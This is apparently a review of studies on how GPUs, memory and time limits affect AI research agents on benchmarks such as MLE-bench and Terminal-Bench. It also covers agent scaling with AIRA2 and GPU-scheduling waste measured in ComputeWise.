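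They tested this version on 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier agent runs on image, video and audio tasks. For each pair, GPT-5 had to pick the program that led to the better test score, counting any later improvements built on it. GPT-5 was right 64.7% of the time when it only read the programs and the history of the search, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when it could also run five minutes of pilot experiments on the H200, 82.8% with 30 minutes, and 84.0% with four hours.

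When Foster and colleagues removed the GPU and left only an ordinary processor, accuracy fell by an amount they call significant and show in a chart. The experiments also took longer. The harness checks the clock only after a command finishes, so a slow experiment can run past the five-minute limit. This makes the result more convincing, because the version without a GPU chose worse even though it could take more time than its budget allowed.

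The loss may have been larger because the prompt tells the agent that it has 45 minutes when it has five. The prompt overstates the limit because agents that knew the true one were too cautious and left time unused. But an agent that plans for 45 minutes on a processor may start a trial that is much too slow to be useful. If it had known the true limit, it might have chosen smaller trials and lost less accuracy.

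The pilot experiments differ from the MLE-bench test in several ways that make a GPU more valuable. GPT-4o had 24 hours in MLE-bench, so a program that ran ten times slower could often still finish, while a pilot experiment that runs ten times slower may produce nothing in its five minutes. The pilot tasks also all used images, video or audio, and none used tabular data, which an ordinary processor handles well. Accuracy over 1,000 pairs can also reveal a small change that a medal rate would miss. GPT-5 is a stronger model than GPT-4o, but the experiment can't show how much that mattered.

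A large drop in this accuracy may lower an agent's final score only slightly. In complete 24-hour runs on text and tabular tasks, with a smaller language model and one H200, agents that chose programs at random reached an average score of 0.684, on a scale where 1 matches the best published result. Choosing by reading alone raised the average to 0.711, and adding pilot experiments on the GPU raised it to 0.729. If agents without a GPU for pilots went back to choosing by reading, they would lose about 0.018. Even that difference is uncertain, since a run with either method had about the same 59% chance of beating a run in which the agent chose programs at random.

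### Memory and processor limits

The best controlled evidence on main memory and processors comes from a study of coding rather than machine learning research. In Terminal-Bench, agents type commands on a Linux system to complete tasks such as compiling a large program or converting code from one language to another. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of a machine. Version 2.0 includes a recommended amount of memory and processor power for each task.

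Engineers at Anthropic noticed that their scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because containers crashed. Their system treated the recommended resources as both a guaranteed minimum and a hard maximum, so it killed any container that exceeded its memory limit even briefly. The leaderboard's system allowed temporary excesses. This discrepancy led to *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), for which the engineers ran the benchmark under six configurations, from strict enforcement to no limit at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks.

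The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limit than with strict enforcement (p < 0.01). In the three settings with published crash rates, the gain did not rise in step with the fall in crashes.

| Resource limit | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| As recommended, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommendation | 2.1% | about 2 points higher (p = 0.40) |
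| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Tripling the limit prevented almost two thirds of the crashes but barely changed the score. According to Anthropic, most of the agents that hit the limit weren't on the way to a correct solution, so they failed for other reasons once they had enough memory. Raising the limit up to threefold mainly makes the evaluation more reliable without making the tasks easier.

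Removing the limit altogether reduced crashes by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4. Even if every prevented crash had turned into a success, more than 2 points of that gain would have to come from runs that hadn't crashed. With plenty of memory, agents could install large software packages, start memory-intensive processes and run test suites that wouldn't otherwise fit, so hardware had been limiting their success on these tasks.

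A memory limit can change which AI model comes out ahead, as well as how high they all score. In one task, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on each other. Some AI models start by installing the standard Python packages for data science, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any code for the task. Others write the mathematics themselves using only what comes with Python, which takes very little memory. A tight limit therefore favours the second group, while a generous one lets both succeed.

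The size of the effect depends on the tasks. Anthropic ran a similar test on SWE-bench, where agents fix reported bugs in existing software, using 227 problems with ten attempts each. Five times the baseline memory raised the success rate by only 1.54 percentage points, because those tasks need less memory. Other Claude models also improved on Terminal-Bench, but by different amounts. Machine learning research is probably closer to Terminal-Bench than to SWE-bench, since loading a large dataset can take far more memory than editing a few files, but nobody has measured the effect of extra memory on it in the same way.

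The study concludes that a lead of less than 3 points on a coding leaderboard deserves scepticism unless the resources are documented and matched. MLE-bench scores may need a wider margin because the entries differ in GPUs and time limits as well as memory. Entries in the *MARS* list have between 150 GB and 512 GB of main memory.

### Setting limits with headroom runs

Anthropic's study also recommends that evaluators set two resource levels for each task, a guaranteed amount and a higher ceiling at which the system kills the container. The evaluator then runs the benchmark at both levels and adjusts the gap until the two scores differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the recommended resources met this test.

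A weakness of the test is that the amount of noise depends on the number of runs. At three times the limit, the observed gain was nearly 2 points. The experiment didn't detect this as a gain (p = 0.40), but a real one is still possible. A smaller experiment would have been noisier and could have passed a looser ceiling. An evaluator could avoid this by deciding in advance how large a difference is acceptable, then running enough attempts to rule out anything larger.

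Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since found that their limits were too tight for some tasks. The version 2.1 notes from Terminal-Bench (2026) list eight of the benchmark's 89 tasks as having too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish consistently. In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), Justin Bauer, a reviewer for the benchmark, says some tasks in version 3.0 looked difficult only because the budget didn't cover the work. He adds that this became clear only from what agents did across the whole set of tasks.

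For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the maintainers followed the method in Anthropic's study. They ran the tasks with far more resources than they expected agents to need, then chose lower limits that left the scores unchanged. They also gave every task the same eight-hour time limit. According to the release notes, the strongest models now rarely or never run out of time, although Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes does. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. So limits that are generous for one model can still restrict a less efficient one.

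The maintainers also count any change to an agent's resources as a new major version, as they do when they add tasks or rewrite the instructions, so everyone has to run the benchmark again. MLE-bench, by contrast, leaves the choice of hardware to developers.

The calibration for version 4.0 covered time, processors and memory but not GPUs, although version 3.0 includes tasks that use them, according to Harbor Hub, which distributes the benchmark. The same method could work for GPUs on tasks scored pass or fail. The evaluator would run each task on a much larger GPU than it seems to need, then try smaller ones until the success rate began to fall.

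Open-ended research tasks are harder to calibrate in this way, because there may be no point at which more hardware stops helping. GPT-4o was still gaining medals after 80 hours on MLE-bench, so any shorter limit would have reduced its medal count. The method also depends on the agent used to set the limit. An evaluator who calibrated the number of GPUs with GPT-4o in AIDE would have seen no clear difference between two, one and none, and might have concluded that MLE-bench doesn't need a GPU. That limit could later restrict a better agent, so the evaluator would need to repeat the calibration with each new generation of agents, including at least one that can use the extra hardware.

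## Experiments with agents built to use several GPUs

The second A10 made no clear difference to GPT-4o's medal rate, but AIDE could only run one experiment at a time. Hambardzumyan and colleagues built AIRA2 to keep several GPUs busy and tested it with one, four and eight on 30 MLE-bench competitions. It scored much higher with four GPUs than with one, and about the same with eight as with four.

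### How AIRA2 shares out its work

AIRA2 keeps a population of programs it has already tried, each with a score. A coordinating program, the orchestrator, passes jobs to a set of workers. Each worker is a language model agent with its own H200 GPU, 12 processor cores and 120 GB of main memory. Once the population has some programs in it, a job goes as follows:

1. The orchestrator picks a program for the worker to improve. In 15% of cases it picks two for the worker to combine.
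2. The worker examines the data, writes code, runs small experiments and fixes errors until it has a new program to submit. The harness stops any single execution after nine hours.
3. The orchestrator runs the new program in a separate container and scores its predictions. The worker sees the score but not the correct answers.
4. The orchestrator adds the program to the population and gives the worker another job straight away, even if other workers are still busy.

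The last step matters because some programs train for minutes and others for hours. If every worker had to wait for the slowest, most of the GPUs would often be idle.

The orchestrator is more likely to pick programs with high scores. In a population of n, the chance that it picks the program ranked r is proportional to (n − r + 1)⁵. With ten programs, it picks the best one 45% of the time, the second-best 27% and the fifth-best about 4%.

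Because of this rule, the orchestrator sometimes returns to a weaker program, which can lead to a better one. In a competition about magnetic interactions between atoms, a worker made its model predict a second quantity, and the score fell. At the next step, the agent saw from the log that training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed and that the model was still improving. It trained a larger model for longer and reached bronze. Combining this program with the data preparation from a much weaker one raised the result to silver, and it eventually reached gold.

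Adding a GPU to AIRA2 also adds a worker with its own processor cores, memory and calls to the language model, so the experiment can't show how much of any gain comes from the GPU alone. A GPU is often idle while its worker reads results or writes code, so having two workers share one GPU might provide part of the gain from adding a second GPU. Hambardzumyan and colleagues always give each worker its own GPU.

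### One, four and eight GPUs

Every run used Gemini 3.0 Pro and lasted 72 hours, with three seeds per competition. The table gives the average percentile rank after 3, 24 and 72 hours.

| GPUs | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 ± 3.9 | 56.8 ± 3.8 | 63.5 ± 3.8 |
| 4 | 56.9 ± 3.6 | 71.2 ± 3.4 | 76.5 ± 3.4 |
| 8 | 59.9 ± 3.6 | 71.8 ± 3.5 | 76.0 ± 3.4 |

Going from one GPU to four raised AIRA2's 24-hour score by 14.4 points, with a combined standard error of 5.1 and a 95% interval of about 4 to 24 points. Hardware therefore limited its score on one GPU. The medal rate also rose, from 41.1% to 55.6%, but this evidence is weaker because the gain is just under two standard errors.

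Going from four GPUs to eight added 0.6 points at 24 hours but subtracted 0.5 at 72 hours. The 95% interval for the 24-hour difference runs from −9 to +10, so the extra four GPUs could have no effect or add several points. The pooled standard errors behind this interval overstate the uncertainty, though the published averages don't show by how much. The three columns come from the same runs, so they aren't three independent tests.

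One reason for the plateau may be that extra computation helps in only some competitions. The eight-GPU runs had used 24 times as many GPU-hours by the end as after three hours, but AIRA2's percentile rank moved by less than two points between those times in ten of the 30 competitions. In five of the ten, it was already above the 97th percentile. In the other five, it started below the 40th and stayed there. For example, it stayed at about the 8th percentile in a competition on detecting toxic comments. These five ranks also stayed below the 40th percentile with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, so more hardware alone is unlikely to fix the poor results. The average rose because of large gains in other competitions, such as from the 49th to the 98th percentile in one on question answering and from the 20th to the 69th in one on converting pictures of molecules into text.

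### Speed and efficiency

Extra GPUs made AIRA2 faster. It scored 56.9 after three hours with four GPUs, but took 24 hours to reach 56.8 with one. Determining whether they also made it more efficient requires comparing runs with equal GPU-hours, such as eight GPUs for three hours and one GPU for 24.

On this measure, Hambardzumyan and colleagues found that eight GPUs started slightly behind, probably because the workers spent the first few GPU-hours building a varied population. Eight GPUs then led by 3.1 points at 24 GPU-hours, 5.2 at 96 and 7.5 at 144. Their explanation is that several workers can develop the same program in different directions before it is clear which is best. A single worker is more likely to settle early on a mediocre approach and keep refining it.

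The evidence for this is weaker than the growing lead makes it seem. The 3.1-point gap at 24 GPU-hours is only 0.6 standard errors. The later gaps require scores for one GPU after 96 and 144 hours, but the published protocol gives each run 72 hours. In the per-competition results, the eight-GPU average is 68.8 after 12 hours (96 GPU-hours), so a gap of 5.2 points implies a score of about 63.6 for one GPU, almost exactly its score at 72 hours. The implied score for one GPU at 144 GPU-hours is also no higher than about 64.

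Either the single-GPU agent stopped improving after 72 hours, or the comparison reuses its 72-hour score for later times. If the score was reused, part of the lead exists only because the single-GPU runs had ended. A formula that Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted to their results predicts that one GPU would gain about three more points between 72 and 144 hours, which would cut the final gap to about five points.

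### Shared results and hidden answers

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also removed parts of AIRA2 one at a time while keeping all eight GPUs. Each removal lowered the average percentile rank, but the size of the drop varied widely.

| Version of AIRA2 | GPUs | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 8 | 71.8 ± 3.5 | 76.0 ± 3.4 |
| One model call per job instead of an interactive worker | 8 | 68.6 ± 3.6 | 73.7 ± 3.6 |
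| Workers share nothing | 8 | 64.0 ± 3.5 | 65.2 ± 3.5 |
| Agents score their own programs | 8 | 56.8 ± 4.2 | 56.3 ± 4.3 |
| Complete | 1 | 56.8 ± 3.8 | 63.5 ± 3.8 |

When the workers shared nothing, the orchestrator only chose the best program at the end. After three hours this version scored 54.7, against 41.3 for the complete agent on one GPU. But it then levelled off, and by 72 hours its lead had shrunk to 1.7 points. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that it effectively wasted seven of its eight GPUs, because one GPU could have reached the same result with more time.

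That conclusion is reasonable for long runs, but a team with only three hours would still benefit from the extra GPUs. The comparison also changes two things at once, because only the single worker built on earlier programs. A version with one GPU and no memory of earlier programs would isolate the effect of the extra GPUs.

The scoring method mattered even more than sharing. The complete agent uses 80% of the labelled data for training. The orchestrator uses another 10% to score programs during the search and the last 10% to choose the final program, and the workers never see the answers for either part. When agents instead chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, eight GPUs did no better at 24 hours than one GPU did when the answers were hidden, and results did not improve over the next 48 hours.

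Self-reported scores can mislead a search, as a bug in one competition showed. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. One program passed text labels to a scoring function that expected numbers, and the function returned an error of zero, a perfect result, whatever the predictions were. A search that relied on this score would never replace that program as its best. Extra GPUs can make this worse because a search that tries more programs is more likely to find one with a false high score.

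Replacing the interactive workers with single model calls lowered the score the least, by 3.2 points at 24 hours and 2.3 at 72, and both differences are well within what chance could produce. Even this simpler agent scored about 10 points higher on eight GPUs at 72 hours than the complete agent did on one GPU.

### A formula for GPUs and hours

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted this formula to runs with one, two, four and eight GPUs:

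P = 100g/(g + 1), where g = 0.973 · log(2.631t + 1) · log(4.854N + 1)

P is the average percentile rank, N the number of GPUs and t the time in hours. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithms, but base 10 reproduces its scores. For one GPU and 24 hours, the two logarithms are 1.81 and 0.77, so g is 1.35 and P is about 57, whereas natural logarithms would give 88.

| GPUs | Formula, 24 hours | Actual | Formula, 72 hours | Actual |
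|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.4 | 56.8 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| 2 | 64.4 | – | 69.5 | – |
| 4 | 69.7 | 71.2 | 74.4 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 73.8 | 71.8 | 78.0 | 76.0 |

The formula accounts for 98% of the variation in the scores it was fitted to (R² = 0.98). But its predictions are too low for four GPUs and too high for eight, because the formula makes P rise with every extra GPU. It would show a gain from the fifth to the eighth GPU even if there were none, so it can't show whether the plateau is real.

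The formula also assumes that P approaches 100 with unlimited GPUs or time. The data provide little support for this assumption, since AIRA2 made almost no progress in several competitions. It also matters little in practice, because at the fitted values eight GPUs would need about 26 years to reach the 90th percentile.

To test whether the formula carries over to another language model, Hambardzumyan and colleagues kept the 4.854, which controls the effect of extra GPUs. They refitted the other two numbers to runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro on one and two GPUs, which changed them from 0.973 to 2.673 and from 2.631 to 0.481. The refitted formula predicted the scores for eight GPUs with a typical error of 3.6 points, which is small given that the refit used no runs with more than two.

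Of the three times checked, the prediction was most accurate at 24 hours, when it was about 82 and AIRA2's actual score was 81.5. It was too low at three hours (62, against an actual 71.7) and too high at 72 hours (87, against 83.1). The test also compared only two models, both versions of Gemini, so it is limited evidence that the effect of extra GPUs depends on the harness and not on the model.

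The formula can also help divide a fixed number of GPU-hours, C, between GPUs and time. Since N × t = C, the product of 4.854N and 2.631t is fixed, and the product of their logarithms is largest when 4.854N = 2.631t. The best number of GPUs is then √(2.631C/4.854), or about 0.74√C, rounded to a whole number. If C doubles, the best split uses about 1.4 times as many GPUs, each running about 1.4 times as long.

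With the 24 GPU-hours that MLE-bench normally allows, using four GPUs for six hours has the highest predicted score, 61, compared with 60 for eight GPUs for three hours and 57 for one GPU for 24 hours. The split matters more with a larger budget. At 192 GPU-hours, eight GPUs for a day would score about 74, and one GPU for eight days would score about 67.

This advice is less reliable for Gemini 3.1. For a budget of 24 GPU-hours, the best choice under the refitted formula is only two GPUs. The formula gives a score of 69 for one GPU after 24 hours and seven points less for eight GPUs after three hours, but the actual score with eight GPUs was 71.7. The formula fits well over 72 hours but can be a poor guide for short runs.

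### Strong agents on one GPU

AIRA2's large gain from extra GPUs is partly due to its low score on one. Hambardzumyan and colleagues say that their design may not suit short runs or single-GPU machines. FM-Agent 2.0 scored 69.6 ± 2.2 on the same 30 competitions in 24 hours, using the same language model and one A800, an older card than AIRA2's H200. That is 12.8 points above AIRA2 on one GPU, nearly as much as AIRA2 gained from three more H200s. FM-Agent 2.0 had an advantage because AIRA2 sets aside 20% of its training data for scoring, but the comparison suggests that a better single-GPU harness can produce much of the gain that extra hardware does.

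CobraAgent, using one GPU, won medals more often than AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1 and eight GPUs (78.9% against 72.2%), but it won gold far less often (16.7 ± 3.3% against 41.1 ± 5.2%). The difference in medal rates could be due to chance, but the difference in gold rates is about four standard errors. More GPUs may therefore help most in turning a good entry into one of the best. AIRA2's own results fit this idea, since its gold rate at 72 hours was 24.4% with one GPU and 40.0% with four.

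After three hours, AIRA2 had used 24 GPU-hours, the same as CobraAgent. At that point its medal rate was 54.4%, more than 24 points below CobraAgent's, and its percentile rank was about the same. The refitted formula predicts a percentile rank of about 69 for AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1 after 24 hours on one GPU, close to CobraAgent's 72.7. Most of AIRA2's lead in percentile rank may therefore come from its extra GPUs. CobraAgent used a mixture of Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Flash model, so the two agents' language models differ even in this comparison.

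Single-GPU agents have also done well on the full set of 75 competitions. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pro² Agent*, gave an agent one A100 per competition. The agent keeps a list of the problems most likely to be limiting its score, along with possible solutions and the evidence for each. It tests one change at a time and updates the list. Its medal rate was 70.7% in a 24-hour run and 76.0% in a separate 48-hour run. The two runs differ by four medals and each was done only once, so it is unclear whether the extra day helped.

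The list made a much clearer difference. On the 22 easiest competitions, with the same GPU and time, the complete agent earned medals in 89.4 ± 1.5% of attempts, compared with 56.1 ± 3.0% for a version that tracked only its code and past scores. This 33-point gain is more than twice AIRA2's gain in medal rate from using four GPUs instead of one, though the ratio is rough because the two experiments used different competitions.

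Other recent agents have had more GPUs on the same 75 competitions. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports a medal rate of 70.2 ± 1.2% with at most two GPUs. In *Praxist* (2026), Li, Murtadha and colleagues ran their own agent, Praxist, and Claude Code on a shared pool of H100s, where each agent could run up to eight single-GPU experiments at once.

| Agent | Language model | GPUs per competition | Hours | Medal rate |
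|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceFlow | DeepSeek V4 Flash | up to 2 | 24 | 70.2% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 1 A100 | 24 | 70.7% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 1 A100 | 48 | 76.0% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | up to 8 H100s | 24 or 36 | 73.3% |
| Praxist | DeepSeek V4 Pro | up to 8 H100s | 24 or 36 | 80.0% |

These results don't show a large advantage for agents with more GPUs, but they don't rule one out. As on the MLE-bench leaderboard, the systems differ in too many other ways, and Chen and colleagues warn that their comparison isn't controlled. The systems also differ in how their final submissions are chosen. For each competition, Li and colleagues count the highest-scoring official attempt that passed their integrity checks. If they used the benchmark's own grades to pick it, Praxist had a large advantage over agents that must choose without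 seeing those grades.

Even two versions of the same agent can be hard to compare. MARS scored 60.4 ± 3.1 on the 30 competitions, and MARS+ scored 69.9 ± 0.2 with the same language model and two GPUs instead of one. According to Chen and colleagues, MARS ran on an A100 and MARS+ on H100s, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding a second GPU.

An agent's explanation for a low score isn't reliable evidence about hardware either. In a competition on finding breast cancer in X-ray images, Pro² Agent raised its validation score from 0.26 to 0.35 with a small network. A larger network made training unstable, and the score fell to 0.04. The agent then tried a slower, steadier form of training, exceeded its limit of four hours per experiment, and recorded the problem as resource-limited. More computing power might have helped, but the first failure was in the training method, and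 the four-hour limit was part of the harness. In the same competition, Li and colleagues' two agents scored 0.28 and 0.47 on the test data, even though they had the same pool of H100s.

### Research loops on a cluster

SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on cloud machines, made the most direct attempt outside MLE-bench to measure the value of many GPUs. It gave Claude Code 16 GPUs for eight hours to run Karpathy's research loop. The agent submitted about 910 experiments and lowered the trained model's error from 1.003 to 0.974 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

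Claw Times reports that the agent reached its best result nine times faster than it did in a simulation with one GPU. Each experiment trains for five minutes, so one GPU could run at most 96 in eight hours. The 16-GPU cluster ran about 9.5 times as many. That is less than 16 times the throughput of one GPU, but it could explain the whole speed-up by itself.

The extra GPUs also changed how the agent searched. With one GPU, it would try one change, check the result and choose the next. With 16, it ran 10 to 13 experiments at a time, including one batch that tested six model widths. A batch can reveal how two settings affect each other, which one-at-a-time changes may miss. But a simulated single-GPU run may not capture how much a real agent would gain from reading each result before designing the next experiment.

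SkyPilot's account is also a vendor's report of a single run, and the cluster mixed H100s with faster H200s. The agent screened ideas on the H100s and checked the promising ones on the H200s. Because the training time was fixed, part of the improvement could come from the faster cards. Not every agent can manage parallel jobs without help. In a test by Garikaparthi and colleagues, one agent cancelled its own jobs and did worse than when it ran them in sequence.

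More GPUs usually bring both more experiments and more agents. Two studies isolate the effect of more agents by keeping the number of experiments or the computing budget fixed. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) compared Karpathy's single-agent loop with a team, normally of nine agents, that shares results and criticises proposals before running them. The team needed 34 experiments to reach an error that the single agent reached in 65. On 24 biomedical tasks with equal computing budgets, the team's average percentile was 74.4 ± 6.2, against 66.1 ± 7.4 for the single agent. This difference could easily be due to chance.

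*KernelArc* (2026) found no consistent improvement from using four agents instead of two to speed up one GPU program, with a total of 100 attempts divided equally among the agents. These were pilot runs on a single task, but they fit AIRA2's results, in which extra workers clearly saved time but may not have made better use of each GPU-hour. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent had its own physical robot to experiment on, and adding more pairs of agents and robots also greatly shortened the time needed to find a successful way of training the robots.

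## Experiments that keep the GPUs fixed and change how they are used

AIRA2 gained from extra GPUs partly because its harness gave each worker a new job as soon as it finished the last one. Many agents have to organise the work themselves, and can leave a GPU idle or use it for experiments that don't affect the result. Several teams have measured this by changing the agent's instructions, tools or harness while keeping the hardware the same.

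### Timing agents on simulated GPUs

ComputeWise, the benchmark by Pakhomov and colleagues, measures how long an agent takes to reach a known correct answer, whereas most benchmarks fix the agent's time and score its result. The score is the agent's time divided by the time a careful schedule takes on the same GPUs, so a ratio of 2 means that the agent took twice as long as the schedule. Idle time counts in full because nobody else can use the GPUs until the agent answers.

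A single run can hold four GPUs for most of a day, so hundreds of runs would be very expensive. Pakhomov and colleagues therefore built simulated GPUs that replay recorded training runs. When the agent's script reaches work meant for a GPU, a modified version of PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, looks for a recording of the same script with the same settings. It waits as long as the original run took and then returns the recorded losses or scores, so the agent can base its next decision on real results.

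In three of the nine tasks, the agent has to fill in a table of results. Every job is necessary, so the agent can save time only by running the jobs in a better order. Two of these tables use the forty evaluations described earlier, one of which takes 8.1 hours. They compare eight ways of storing a language model's key-value cache, the intermediate results it keeps while generating text.

In the other six tasks, the agent makes a decision under a stated rule, and an early result can make later jobs unnecessary. One task uses the same forty evaluations, but the agent must decide which cache methods score within 2 points of the uncompressed model on every type of work. With careful scheduling, the agent needs to run only 19 of the forty. It can skip the 8.1-hour evaluation because the method being tested has already failed a 22-minute one.

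### Nineteen hours for a four-hour answer

The clearest example of waste is the task of choosing among nine optimizers. An optimizer qualifies if its loss at step 1,000 is at least 0.005 lower than the baseline's and training takes at most 25% longer. The agent can launch 50 training runs, five for the baseline and five for each candidate. Each run takes 68 to 142 minutes, and all 50 take 70.6 GPU-hours.

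Eight of the nine candidates show in the first half hour of training that they can't qualify. A careful engineer would stop them then and complete only ten runs, presumably those of the baseline and the remaining candidate. This takes 15.4 GPU-hours, or 4.0 hours on four GPUs.

Claude Opus 5.5 instead trained all fifty to the end. It gave the right answer after 19.0 hours, a ratio of 4.8. It held the four GPUs for 76 GPU-hours, though the answer needed only about a fifth of that. Someone monitoring utilisation would have seen almost nothing wrong, because the GPUs were busy 93% of the time.

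The comparison is slightly unfair to Claude, because the careful schedule relies on knowing in advance which candidate will qualify. Without that knowledge, the ratio would be about 9% lower, or roughly 4.4. A cautious researcher might also want five runs of every optimizer, but stopping each run as soon as its outcome under the rule was clear would still bring the total to 6.5 hours. Claude wasn't unusual, since nine of the twelve unaided runs on this task, across several models, completed all fifty training runs.

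### Needed, unneeded and idle time

Pakhomov and colleagues tested eight language models without any help, in 148 runs across the nine tasks. The agents used 52% of their GPU time for work the answer needed and 22% for work it didn't, and left the GPUs idle for the other 26%. Among the 125 runs with a ratio, the median run took 1.44 times as long as the careful schedule, and about a quarter took at least twice as long.

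The mix of waste depends heavily on the task.

| Task | Careful schedule (hours) | Needed | Unneeded | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of cache methods, jobs listed | 9.06 | 71% | 1% | 28% |
| Table of cache methods, jobs in a folder | 9.05 | 71% | 2% | 28% |
| Table of cache and other methods, eight GPUs | 8.10 | 53% | 1% | 46% |
| Which cache methods stay within 2 points | 4.67 | 23% | 38% | 39% |
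| Which of five optimizer setups to adopt, version A | 5.59 | 66% | 20% | 15% |
| Which of five optimizer setups to adopt, version B | 5.60 | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| Which of nine optimizers to adopt | 3.97 | 22% | 69% | 9% |
| Which of three optimizers is best, with 95% confidence | 4.09 | 42% | 40% | 17% |
| Which of seven data filters to use | 1.63 | 70% | 0% | 30% |

On the three tables, most of the idle time came from starting the longest job too late. In 32 of 38 runs, agents started it more than an hour in, and the median start was at 3.4 hours. An 8.1-hour job started at that point can't finish before 11.5 hours, and the other GPUs run out of work before it ends. The instructions for one table listed this job 36th of forty, and no file gave its length. Agents could have identified the longest job by first running two examples from each evaluation, which would have added only 0.3% to the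 time on the simulated GPUs.

Some idle time is unavoidable. On the eight-GPU table, even the best schedule leaves GPUs idle 17.6% of the time while the longest job finishes.

Agents can also waste time between jobs. Claude Opus 5.5 ran the data-filter task three times with the same 16 training jobs, but one run took 1.74 hours and another took 3.68. In the slow run, the agent prepared each dataset with a single processor task, and all four GPUs were idle for two hours between groups of training jobs. In the remaining run, the agent waited 15 minutes after the jobs finished before answering.

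High GPU utilisation is weak evidence of efficiency. Of the 24 unaided runs that kept their GPUs at least 90% busy, 16 took at least 1.25 times as long as the careful schedule.

### Reminders and schedulers

Pakhomov and colleagues tested two ways to get agents to keep their GPUs busy. In one test, they added a sentence asking the agent to leave no GPU idle until every run had finished. In a separate test, they gave the agent a job scheduler, which keeps a queue and starts the next job when a GPU becomes free. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 62 runs with neither, 55 with the sentence and 54 with the scheduler.

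| Share of GPU time | Unaided | Sentence | Scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle although a job could have started | 5.9% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Idle with no job to start | 22.4% | 22.3% | 21.5% |
| Unneeded work | 21.3% | 26.3% | 24.6% |
| Needed work (the remainder) | 50.4% | 50.9% | 51.3% |

Both remedies reduced idle time, but nearly all of the recovered time went into unneeded work. The sentence cut idle time by 5.4 percentage points and increased unneeded work by 5.0 points.

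The wording of the sentence may be part of the cause, because an agent can read it as an instruction to run everything available. In the nine-optimizer task, three of the six unaided runs launched fewer than fifty jobs, while all twelve runs with the sentence or scheduler launched 49 or 50. In version A of the five-setup task, one setup proves too slow six minutes into its first run. Agents still trained it to the end three times in 11 of the 12 runs with a remedy, compared with one of the six runs without. A scheduler has a similar weakness, because it makes it easy to queue every job at once and has no way to identify which jobs matter.

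Neither remedy includes an instruction to start the longest job first. On the two four-GPU tables, the median start of the 8.1-hour job moved later, from 4.0 hours to 5.6 with the sentence and 5.4 with the scheduler. But Claude Haiku improved on the eight-GPU table, where its ratio fell from 2.13 to 1.26 because it started the longest job sooner.

The same remedies worked well on simpler tasks. In an earlier test, Claude Sonnet was given fourteen jobs of 6 to 27 minutes each. It divided them among four GPUs in advance, and three GPUs ran out of work while jobs still waited for the fourth. All eight unaided runs took 1.45 times as long as the best schedule. The median ratio fell to 1.02 with the reminder sentence and to 1.08 with the scheduler, in two runs each. A reminder can therefore help when every job is necessary and none is much longer than the rest.

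Brilliantov and colleagues tested a reminder on open-ended tasks with a real GPU. Their agent, Malena, runs GLM 5.2 in one long coding session with a single A100. When CPU or GPU use fell below 50%, the harness sent a message encouraging the agent to use its resources more efficiently, at most once every five minutes. They ran the agent with these reminders for 12 hours on each of 14 MLE-bench competitions.

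The reminders lowered Malena's average percentile rank from 58.8 to 51.1, a difference of 7.8 points (95% interval 1.7 to 13.9). The medal rate also fell, from 40.3% to 30.4%, although that drop could be due to chance. The best submission by true test score was worse too, so choosing the wrong submission at the end doesn't fully explain the decline.

It is hard to tell whether the advice or the interruptions made the results worse. Over 12 hours, the harness could have sent as many as 144 messages. It could also have sent a message while the GPU was fully busy, if the program was using only a few of the 12 processor cores. In another test, with 24 hours on 29 competitions, just four messages about the elapsed time lowered the percentile rank by 5.5 points (95% interval 0.7 to 10.7).

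Information the agent could request may have helped more. Malena normally has a tool that reports hardware use and the time left, and tools for running jobs in the background. Removing all of them lowered its medal rate by 8.9 points (95% interval 1.7 to 15.9), while removing only the background-job tools had no clear effect. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the agent struggles to track time without the reporting tool.

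### Background and parallel jobs

Malena's background-job tools let it start a long training run and write code or read results while the run continues. Over 24 hours on 29 competitions, its medal rate was 59.4% with these tools and 62.1% without them, a difference well within chance. With only one GPU, simultaneous training runs still have to share it.

Garikaparthi and colleagues found a larger problem when they gave their GPT-5 agent a tool for launching several training runs and checking on them later. They scored each ResearchGym task by dividing the agent's result by the published method's result, counting a missing result as zero. The average score was 0.394 without the tool and 0.132 with it, and the share of subtasks completed fell from 26.5% to 11.2%.

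The logs show how the tool caused trouble. On a reinforcement learning task, the agent started three jobs and saw nothing in their log files. It assumed they had failed, cancelled all three after 52 minutes and finished with a score of zero. On an image-search task, it saw an error message but kept checking the job without investigating the error, which appeared again 22 messages later.

The size of the harm is uncertain because the agent seems to have had only one run per task with the tool and three without. Its scores without the tool varied widely between runs. If they varied as much with it, the gap between the averages is only about 1.5 combined standard errors. On one of the five tasks, the run with the tool scored 0.660, above the average of 0.403 for the three runs without it.

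Newer agents may be better at running several jobs. In ComputeWise, unaided agents spent only 5% of the time with a GPU idle while a job was ready to start. The figure is low partly because of how Pakhomov and colleagues chose their tasks, but an agent that regularly cancelled healthy jobs would have struggled to finish.

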